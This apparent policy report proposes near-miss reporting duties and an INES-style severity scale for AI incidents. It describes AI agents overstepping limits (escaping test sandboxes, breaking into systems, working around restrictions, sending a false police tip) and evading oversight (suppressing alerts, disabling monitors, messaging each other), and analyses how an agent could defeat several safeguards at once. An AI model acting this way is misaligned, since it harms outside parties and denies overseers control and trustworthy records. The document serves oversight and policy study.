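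The EU's Code of Practice more plausibly covers the break-in itself. It is disputed whether the AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, but one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. If the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days from 20 July to report it. Even if the EU first heard of it from the company's blog post on 21 July, as Benifei complained, OpenAI had not yet missed the deadline. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

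A duty to report near misses could have brought in an authority earlier, depending on the deadline.

| What OpenAI's staff found | Report due after 24 hours | After 72 hours | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved internet access, about 26 May | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Agents probing the network, 27 June | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents in control of a service, 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |

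The break-in began on 11 July. Under California's 15-day deadline, only the May report would have arrived before then. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, all three would have, although the authority would have had only three days to act on the last. An official who read the June report might still have agreed with OpenAI's staff that the test could continue. A second report a week later about agents from the same hacking tests would have been much harder to dismiss.

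State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. The bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours any event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own.

OpenAI opposed that bill but asked in August for a stronger SB 53. It wants developers to monitor models in training or testing for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Because of the word "could", the proposal would cover some events that cause no harm. But on a natural reading it would leave out the warnings of 27 June and 5 July, because they involved OpenAI's own network and not a third party's. A duty to monitor for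 such events would also not, by itself, require developers to report them.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance provisions, neither of which was designed for AI.

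According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the state learned of about two-thirds of these incidents only because it opened an investigation after a serious attack.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His reply has some merit, because Bonta would have had less evidence against a company that had found and disclosed nothing.

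Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only about $265,000, but a court could count violations in ways that produce a much larger sum.

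### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July, it announced that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access (The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which covers a later and larger review). Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

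On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

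In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did no harm. If detectives had believed it, they might have wasted time or suspected an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

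None of the rules in the first table seems to have required anyone to report the tip. It caused no injury or damage, and nothing suggests the model was trying to deceive Anthropic. Haiku may also have used too little training compute for SB 53 to require a report, since the law only encourages reports about smaller models.

A shorter deadline might not have helped much either. California's 15 days start when the developer *discovers* an incident, so a company that doesn't check what its agents have done can miss an event for months without breaking the rule. A duty to report near misses therefore needs to come with a separate duty to check for them.

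### What each definition would have caught

The next table assumes a list that includes unauthorised access to any network or system, and a developer that has written a safety case for its internal tests.

| Event | List of named events | Probability of harm | Weakened claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet in May | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents probe its network in June | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
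| OpenAI's agents take over an internal service in July | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests run with an internet connection by mistake | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | Only if the list includes unapproved actions on outside websites | Probably not | Only if Anthropic had claimed that its agents respect restrictions |

The probability test works worst, largely because data is so scarce. Suppose one of 80 losses of control at OpenAI led to a serious attack on another company. The observed rate would be 1.25%, but the data would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 7%. If the law required a report whenever the chance of serious harm was above 1%, nobody could say whether the June event qualified.

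The list does well, but only because it is easy to write one after the fact. Few drafters in 2025 would have thought to include agents that leave each other messages. Under Ortega's rule, those messages would have been reportable as soon as staff noticed them, if the developer had claimed its agents could not communicate. The best definition is probably a short list, with Ortega's rule for everything else. The authority could use probability later to decide which reports to investigate first.

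### The elements of a duty

Any developer with a model above a warning threshold should have to report near misses, whether or not it has released the model. So should companies that build or run tests for the developer, since an outside partner built the tests in which Anthropic's models reached real systems. Victims and members of the public should be able to use the same channel. California's portal already allows this, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

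A first list of reportable events could have four items:

- an AI agent gains access to a network, account or system without permission, or acts on an outside website in a way nobody approved
- a model disables or evades monitoring, or falsifies a record of what it did
- someone gains unauthorised access to the weights of a model above a warning threshold
- a safeguard that the developer's safety case relies on stops working for more than a day.

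Developers would also have to report anything else that shows a claim in the safety case to be false. To find such events, they should have to check, within a week, the records of any agent with live internet access. Automated monitors could do most of the checking.

| Deadline | Developer | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after discovery | Reports events that are still going on or have reached someone else's systems, and tells those affected | Answers within a day and decides whether to order a temporary halt |
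| 72 hours | Reports all other serious near misses | Asks questions and checks for similar reports |
| 30 days | Explains the cause and the proposed fix | Replies in writing within another 30 days, accepting the fix or requiring a different one |
| Every month | Sends a summary of minor events | Publishes totals and looks for patterns |

These deadlines are suggestions. A developer will rarely understand the cause of an event within 24 hours, so the first report should be brief, and a mistake in it should carry no penalty if the developer corrects it promptly.

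SB 53's form has fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A near-miss report should also state which safeguards failed, which ones held, which claim the event weakened and whether anything similar has happened before. It should leave out technical instructions for repeating an attack. The developer can send those directly to whoever has to fix the flaw, as OpenAI did with the maker of the software its agents exploited. The developer should also preserve the original records from several independent systems, because METR's findings suggest that a model's own transcript isn't always reliable.

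Staff who report near misses need protection from their employers, and developers that report them need protection from fines. SB 53 already protects employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, but it should cover all staff and contractors, since the first person to see a near miss may have a different job. Lawmakers should bar the authority from fining a developer for a near miss that it reported fully and on time. This protection shouldn't cover harm to others, false reports or known faults that the developer left unfixed.

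In aviation and nuclear power, people have sometimes reported a danger and nobody acted, so the authority needs duties of its own. The most useful may be to warn other developers quickly. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, and an anonymous alert in June could have let it start a month earlier. The authority could leave out the company's name and describe only the kind of failure.

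The authority should also be able to appoint outside investigators for the worst cases and decide what they examine. With legal powers, these investigators would not depend on a company's invitation. The Decoder reported that METR has asked companies to keep systematic records of such events and let independent researchers study, or at least review, the most serious ones. METR's inquiry into the break-in was valuable, and OpenAI gave it more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates and topics, and could remove most non-public information from the published version. The inquiry did not cover the earlier events in training or OpenAI's handling of the incident. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of its editing decisions.

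### When near misses repeat

Repeated near misses should sometimes move a developer to a stricter level, but not simply because it has filed many reports. If the tenth report in a year brought tighter controls, a company that had filed nine would have a strong reason not to look for another near miss. A better trigger is a second near miss with the same cause as one the developer already knew about.

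At OpenAI, agents misused the same internal service in May and again in June. Under this rule, the June event would have moved the company to the stricter level, and it could not have continued its hacking tests until an outside reviewer had confirmed that the service was secure. OpenAI says its staff did not connect the two events at the time, but an authority that had both reports might have. The delay to the tests seems minor compared with what followed.

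Near misses that a developer hid should count more heavily than those it reported. If inspectors or a whistleblower uncovered a hidden one, that alone could move the developer up a level. The developer would return to the normal level once the reviewer had confirmed the fix and a set period, perhaps six months, had passed without a recurrence.

### Objections to the duty

The authority might receive more reports than it can handle. Even if ten developers each had 80 serious events a year, it would receive about 15 reports a week, which looks manageable. But Ortega's rule could produce far more if developers applied it to every small failure. Anthropic's larger review covered 481 million transcripts. If only one in 100,000 contained something that weakened a claim, Anthropic alone would have to file about 4,800 reports. Monthly summaries would cover most of these, and software could sort them.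 The authority would still need considerably more staff than the EU's AI Office had when enforcement began.

Developers also worry that a report will become evidence against them. This worry is reasonable, because in the California lawsuit Bonta cites OpenAI's own statement in October that agents had managed to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A lawyer who read the complaint might well advise other companies to disclose as little as possible. Protecting timely reports from being used this way would ease part of the worry. Prosecutors would lose some evidence, although they could still demand a company's original records, as Bonta's office did with a subpoena in September. That loss is justified for near misses, which the authority may never hear about otherwise, but not for incidents with victims, who often know that something has happened.

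The hardest objection to answer fully is that the wording is vague. "Weakens a claim" leaves room for argument, and a developer could be punished for an honest mistake or escape by reading the phrase narrowly. But SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk" is no clearer, and under that law a developer that decides an event falls short tells no one. With the named list, staff would not have to interpret anything in the most common cases. For other cases, the authority could publish worked examples every few months and penalise a failure to report only when a similar example had already appeared. OpenAI has asked Congress for "clear incident-reporting rules", so it would be hard for the company to object to a list of events it has already had.

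## Rating AI events on a common international scale

An authority that receives near-miss reports from AI developers has to decide which matter most and which other countries should hear about. Governments already make both decisions in other fields. Nuclear regulators rate events on a scale from 0 to 7, and health officials answer four questions to decide whether they must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about an outbreak.

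### The nuclear scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) dates from 1990. It is meant for telling the public quickly how serious an event is, in terms that mean the same in every country. Most of the examples below come from the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009).

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | An event with no safety significance |
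| 1 | Anomaly | A fresh fuel assembly drops during refuelling, without damage |
| 2 | Incident | Two of a reactor's four backup generators fail to supply power |
| 3 | Serious incident | Ice leaves a running reactor with no backup power of its own |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One person dies from radiation |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Explosion of a waste tank at Mayak in the Soviet Union, 1957 |
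| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986, and Fukushima, 2011 |

Each step up the scale is supposed to mean an event about ten times as severe. National officials rate an event on three criteria, and the highest rating counts. The first is the effect on people and the environment, which officials judge by radiation doses or, in large accidents, by how much radioactive material escaped. The second is damage to the barriers and controls inside a plant. Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 on this criterion, even though little radiation got out. The third, defence in depth, covers events in which some safeguards failed but others prevented harm.

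Without the third criterion, all such events would be rated Level 0. For a running reactor, the rating depends on how much of the safety equipment still worked, whether the event required it to operate, and how likely that need was. At most other nuclear sites, officials count the independent layers of protection still in place and consider the worst accident that could have followed if they had all failed. They can add a level if one cause could have defeated several safeguards, or if the event exposed bad procedures or a poor safety culture. The rating can reach Level 3, the maximum under this criterion, only if the worst accident would have reached Level 5 or above.

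In the example with the generators, an electrical fault cut a reactor off from the grid, and a voltage surge stopped two of the four generators from connecting. The reactor still had more than enough cooling, so the basic rating was 1. Officials raised it to 2 because the same surge could easily have disabled all four. In the example with the ice, the reactor ran for about an hour with no backup power. It didn't need any during that hour, but the grid failed just over an hour later, when only half the backup supply had returned. The event is rated Level 3, although nobody was hurt and no radioactive material escaped.

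### Three ratings for Fukushima

Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident Level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April, although most of the radiation had escaped in March. The French regulator had rated the accident Level 6 by 15 March.

The rules partly explain the delay. When a large release is possible but hasn't happened, officials are likely to base the provisional rating on what has occurred so far. A reactor on its way to a meltdown can therefore have a modest rating, as could an AI agent still spreading through a network. Japan also rated the reactors separately at first, which made a single disaster look like several smaller ones.

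The scale also stops at 7. In April 2011 the regulator estimated Fukushima's release at 370,000 terabecquerels (a measure of radioactivity, adjusted for the type of material). That was about 7% of the 5.2 million estimated for Chernobyl, yet both accidents have the same rating. Newspapers could truthfully report that Fukushima was "as bad as Chernobyl" on the official scale, which is the sort of confusion INES was meant to prevent.

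According to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, states use the scale voluntarily and should not use it to trigger an emergency response or to compare countries' safety. A separate treaty, adopted after Chernobyl, requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, whatever its rating. A dispute over the rating therefore need not delay the notification.

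### The WHO's four questions

Under the International Health Regulations, a government that learns of an unusual outbreak asks four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. It doesn't have to know the cause of an outbreak before reporting it. Officials can answer the questions on the first day, when they could only guess at a severity rating.

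The WHO's own decision is cruder, because its Director-General, advised by a committee of experts, either declares a public health emergency of international concern or doesn't. The committee was divided over the new coronavirus when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January. In the week between, the WHO had no formal lower level of alarm to use.

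A review committee proposed a lower alert level in 2021, called a World Alert and Response Notice, and a draft of the later amendments to the International Health Regulations included an "early action alert". A lower level could give countries time to prepare, but it could also bring travel bans sooner or make the full emergency declaration seem less urgent. The amendments that states adopted in June 2024 left out the lower level and added one above the existing declaration, the "pandemic emergency". This is a discouraging precedent for getting states to agree on warnings below an AI red line, though the 24-hour duty to notify already gives health officials a different kind of early signal.

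### Scales that measure harm

Existing AI scales mostly grade harm that has already happened. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores ten types of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The OECD has three tiers, from "AI incident" through "serious AI incident" to "AI disaster". The Chinese guidelines on generative AI sort incidents into four levels. China's general standard for cybersecurity incidents grades them by the importance of the system affected, the losses to its operator and the harm to society. None of these scales grades a near miss by the safeguards that remained, which an AI version of INES would have to do.

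RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that AI companies' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation (passing an event to a higher national or international level).

### Eight questions for AI incidents

The most detailed proposal is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Like the WHO's system, it is a way to decide who should be told about an event. An assessor works through eight questions in order.

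| Question | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the event? | If not, discard it |
| 2. Is the event in scope? | The framework excludes no field |
| 3. Has a model given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone stolen dangerous weights, or can the developer no longer be sure of stopping its system? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4. Is the event part of a pattern? | If so, assess the related events together |
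| 5. Has any type of harm reached Level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Has harm crossed a border, or does stopping its spread require another country's help? | Usually escalate |
| 7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Could a near miss that would have reached Level 4 or 5 happen to other developers or in other countries? | If so, send an alert; if not, discard it |

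Escalation calls for an international response, while an alert shares information or offers help. Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten cases.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China use Claude Code to spy on several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok make sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm | Escalate |
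| Russian military intelligence uses AI in an influence campaign | Escalate |
| The same campaign plants propaganda online for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, leaves its database open | Alert |
| An AI agent publishes an attack on a programmer who rejected its code | Alert |
| Police in India stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
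| The Israeli army reportedly uses AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly doesn't warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |

The ricin case was a near miss with a weapon. Police made arrests in November 2025 and seized chemicals, but no public evidence showed whether the accused, a qualified doctor, had used AI, so the case failed the first question. If investigators had confirmed that AI helped with the ricin, the case would have gone straight to escalation under the third question.

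Discarding it looks like a mistake even under the framework's own rules, which keep an event under review when evidence of AI's role is incomplete. Gomez and colleagues ask whether suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" status. Such cases probably do, because only the police and the chatbot's developer would have the records to settle the matter, and neither is likely to share them quickly.

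Discarding the targeting case because it was military was another contradiction, since the second question excludes no field. The case was also the most severe of the ten by the team's estimate. Gomez and colleagues suggest referring such cases elsewhere or at least recording them, which would be better than discarding them.

### Harm that comes late or adds up

Gomez and colleagues mainly criticize existing law because most of its triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may notice that someone has copied its weights but will rarely see what the thief does with them, so under a law such as SB 53 it can't tell whether the theft is reportable. Gomez and colleagues would escalate without confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. This reasoning underlies the third question, which works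 like the WHO's list of diseases.

Events that are minor on their own can also add up to greater harm. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 on the harm scale, but all of them together might rate 4 or 5. The framework groups events with the same technical cause if they occur within about 30 days of each other. The window is 60 days for events involving similar settings or groups of users, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models.

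These windows seem too short. The Russian campaign ran for more than a year, and assessors would have to treat any new event discovered after the window closed as separate. EU rules for computer failures at banks use a rolling six-month window, which would miss fewer connections between related events.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Since these people live in many countries, the sixth question would always lead to escalation, and governments would soon ignore it. Gomez and Machado's summary of their work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, instead proposes defining an acceptable baseline and escalating when the rate changes enough. A rise from 0.07% to 0.10%, for example, would mean about 240,000 more people.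 The difficulty with this approach is that somebody has to decide that the initial rate, with 560,000 people affected, is acceptable.

The full paper lists three design flaws in current rules: waiting for harm, judging events one at a time, and using legal terms that nobody can test quickly. A shorter companion paper adds a fourth, which is treating a continuous harm as a single event.

### One near miss, rated two ways

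The Moltbook case shows how much a rating depends on what it measures. In January 2026, researchers from the security company Wiz got into the network's database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, which let software act as a particular account. An intruder could have taken over AI agents, some of which had permission to use financial tools. The researchers told Moltbook, which secured the database within hours.

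Gomez and colleagues rated the harm done at 2 to 3 out of 5, which is too low for escalation. They rated the harm a malicious intruder could have done at 4 to 5.

Rating near misses by how many safeguards remain requires a rule for converting that number into a level. An AI scale could, for example, cap near misses at Level 3, as INES does, and assign Level 1 if three independent safeguards remain, Level 2 if two remain, and Level 3 if one or none remains.

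| Safeguard | Did it hold? |
|---|---|
| Access controls on the database | No |
| Protection of the tokens inside it | No |
| Detection of the intruders by Moltbook | Apparently not, since the researchers reported themselves |
| Limits on what the agents could spend | Unknown |
| Fraud checks by banks and payment companies | Probably, though nothing tested them |

The event is rated Level 3 whether or not the spending limits would have worked. Had they failed, it would be at Level 3 already. If they would have worked, two safeguards remained, which puts the event at Level 2, but INES adds a level when a single cause can defeat several safeguards, and one open database exposed every account. The researchers' honesty doesn't count as a safeguard, because the next people to find the database might have been thieves.

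No other country would need to be told about Moltbook based on the harm it did, but it was as serious as a near miss can be when rated by the safeguards remaining. The two ratings can't be subtracted directly because their scales have different lengths. The gap is easier to measure in the running example, in which a biology filter failed over a weekend and only a supplier's refusal stopped the plot. An AI version of INES would rate that event Level 0 for harm and Level 3 for safeguards. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below, the two ratings differ by a factor of a thousand.

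The framework's eighth question caught Moltbook, but it can produce at most an alert. The same limit would probably have applied to OpenAI's agents on 5 July 2026, when they controlled an internal service but OpenAI could still stop them and nobody outside the company had been harmed. An INES-style rating of 3 would have conveyed more urgency six days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Why counting safeguards is harder for AI

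A pump in a nuclear plant doesn't try to defeat the other pumps. An AI agent that finds a way around one monitor may use it on the rest, so the safeguards are less independent than they look. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that in 5% of cases the agent finds a method that defeats all three:

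0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

The chance of total failure is about 50 times higher. INES's extra level represents a factor of only ten, so it would not make up the difference. Assessors could address this by counting safeguards as a single layer if one agent could plausibly defeat them all in the same way.

INES also excludes malicious acts and military uses. An AI scale with the same exclusions would not have covered the espionage, the influence campaign or the ricin plot. It would also be unclear whether an agent's deliberate evasion of its monitors counted as a malfunction or a malicious act.

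### Who should assign the rating

The developer knows most about an event but has the strongest reason to rate it low, so it should supply the facts and leave the rating to someone else. Under INES, each state appoints an official to rate events on its territory. When a transport event involves several states, the IAEA suggests that the state where the harm occurs normally provide the rating, or the state that sent the package if only paperwork or packaging failed.

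Applying this to AI would let Australia rate the intrusion into its health statistics service by an OpenAI model. The United States would rate near misses inside American laboratories, and China would rate those inside Chinese ones. The governments with the most to lose from a high rating would therefore be the ones rating near misses. In 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. This made the low early ratings of the Fukushima accident harder to trust, though it doesn't show that anyone held them down.

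It might be better for the national authority to publish a provisional rating within three days and for a small panel of engineers from several countries to review anything rated Level 2 or above. Any affected state could publish its own rating beside the official one, with reasons given for both if they differed. The panel would need access to the developer's records, which governments may refuse for their most advanced models.

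Even honest assessors will disagree. Gomez and colleagues give two accounts of why the Grok case was escalated. In one, the combined harm was enough by itself. In the other, no type of harm reached Level 4, and the case was escalated because the images had spread across borders. If one team can interpret its own scale in two ways, a single rating from a government under pressure deserves less confidence than it will probably get. Assessors should be free to publish a range, such as "Level 2 to 3", along with a list of the safeguards they counted.

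The rating should not decide whether a state has to notify others. If Level 3 triggered a duty to notify and Level 2 did not, officials would have a reason to find one more safeguard that had held, so they could rate the event lower. A fixed list of events, like the WHO's list of four diseases, is harder to manipulate and quicker to apply. States could notify each other of listed events within 24 hours, then use the rating to decide which events the panel should investigate first.

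## Getting rival states and companies to report

A 24-hour duty to notify does little if a state or company expects to be better off keeping quiet. A developer can't explain how an agent broke out of a test without revealing how capable the agent is and where the defences are weak. Sometimes it also has to reveal what training was under way. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in revealed all of this and described an internal research model that customers couldn't use.

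Reporting can also harm the company or state that does it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites one of the company's own statements. A company may also lose customers or investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. A state risks sanctions, and a rival may respond to the news by speeding up.

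### When reporting pays

Let *S* be the loss from disclosure, *A* the help that a reporter receives, *F* the extra penalty for concealment and *p* the chance of being found out. A government that reports ends up with *A* − *S*. One that conceals loses *S* + *F* if someone finds out and nothing if nobody does, so on average it ends up with −*p*(*S* + *F*). Reporting therefore pays when

*A* + *pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*S*

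or, rearranged, when *p* is at least (*S* − *A*) ÷ (*S* + *F*). With *S* = 10, *A* = 1 and *F* = 20, that is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. The units are arbitrary, but they make it possible to compare policies.

| Change to the example | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| No penalty for concealment | 90% |
| Twice the penalty | 18% |
| Four times the help | 20% |
| Half the loss, but only for those who report | 13% |
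| Discovery comes late, when the secret has lost half its value | 36% |

Late discovery is a particular problem in AI, where a secret about a model may be worth little after a few months.

The formula treats a state as one decision-maker, but bad news usually passes through several people who each have something to lose. If officials at each of three levels pass on 80% of the bad reports they receive, only about half reach the top.

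Economists have built fuller models of the same choice for disease outbreaks. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, found that a country that gets better at detecting its own outbreaks may not report more, because other countries find a report based on good tests more believable and react to it more strongly. Informal surveillance by outsiders, such as news reports, is less likely to discourage disclosure. Trade restrictions based on fear of an *undetected* outbreak can encourage reporting, because a country that is already losing trade has less to lose by reporting.

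Some evidence suggests that governments respond to these incentives. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Reporting fell after stricter vaccination rules for pilgrims to Mecca in 1988 worsened the consequences of admitting an outbreak. After 1996, when a new scheme supplied vaccine to countries that reported an outbreak, more countries that had not been reporting outbreaks began to do so.

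### Chernobyl, Sverdlovsk and Omicron

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told the world nothing until the evening of 28 April, almost 68 hours later, when it issued a statement of only a few sentences. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive dust and Swedish diplomats had started asking questions.

Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, any country that an accident could affect, and to give the accident's time, place and nature. A companion treaty on assistance, adopted the same day, covers *A* in the formula. The notification treaty applies to any reactor, including one on a military submarine, but leaves notice of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. The five recognised nuclear powers said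 they would give such notice anyway. An AI agreement could likewise require notice of any escaped agent, civilian or military, and leave notice voluntary for accidents whose disclosure would reveal how a weapon works.

The treaty sets no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The levels abroad were too low to harm anyone, so the treaty may not have required a report. The case still shows that good monitoring can establish that a release happened without leading anyone to explain it.

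In April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked about the outbreak the next year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role only in 1992. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so an honest report would have admitted a violation. If that raised *S* from 10 to 50 in the example, the chance of discovery would have had to be 70% for reporting to be the better choice, and the treaty had no inspectors.

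On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the WHO about the coronavirus variant later named Omicron. Britain announced travel restrictions on six southern African countries the next day, and the United States and many others soon followed. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in detecting variants, much as Malani and Laxminarayan's model would predict. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the bans were also late.

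South Africa may have had little to gain from silence, since scientists in Botswana and Hong Kong had found the same variant. When *p*, the chance that others will find out anyway, is close to 1, reporting is the better choice even without help. But most AI near misses happen inside a company, where no outsider is looking.

### When a warning makes a rival speed up

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a drawback of warning that the simple formula includes only as part of *S*. A laboratory finds proof that its model has a dangerous capability, and can warn the public or stay silent. A warning lets defenders prepare. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a rival who hears the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

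In Ding's worked example, 70% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced. When reporting is worth 4 units to a laboratory, 18% of the advanced laboratories and 28% of the others issue a warning, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If the government pays more for reports, raising that value to 7 units, a third of the advanced laboratories and half of the others issue a warning. But the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the risk of an accident is higher than if no laboratory had warned.

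Adding a confidential channel works much better. Suppose it reaches fewer defenders, so that a confidential report prevents only two-thirds as many accidents as a public one. If a public report is still worth 4 units and a confidential one slightly less, about 31% of advanced laboratories and 33% of the others now report through one channel or the other. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it did without the confidential channel. The effect is still small in absolute terms, with overall risk falling from 3.6% to about 3.4%. The model also assumes that the confidential channel never leaks.

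There is little evidence that real companies behave like this. Ding reports that OpenAI began work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but that was a response to news of progress rather than to a safety warning. Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws, but it is not possible to tell from public records whether OpenAI changed its plans as a result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

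### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

Later findings were more sensitive. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) identifies the recipients as the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google also reported some progress.

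The public learned much less. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. The companies' statement named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the dates of their discoveries. It mentioned reporting to the US government but to no other, although other countries also depend on internet encryption.

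The NSA had already asked the laboratories to pause this research. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic had been on hold since October, that Google had almost stopped in November, and that OpenAI had paused too, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei, however, thought it unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first.

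Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that companies should disclose dangerous findings carefully and allow time for repairs, but that slowing the research is a mistake. People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many independent cryptographers would make the same case.

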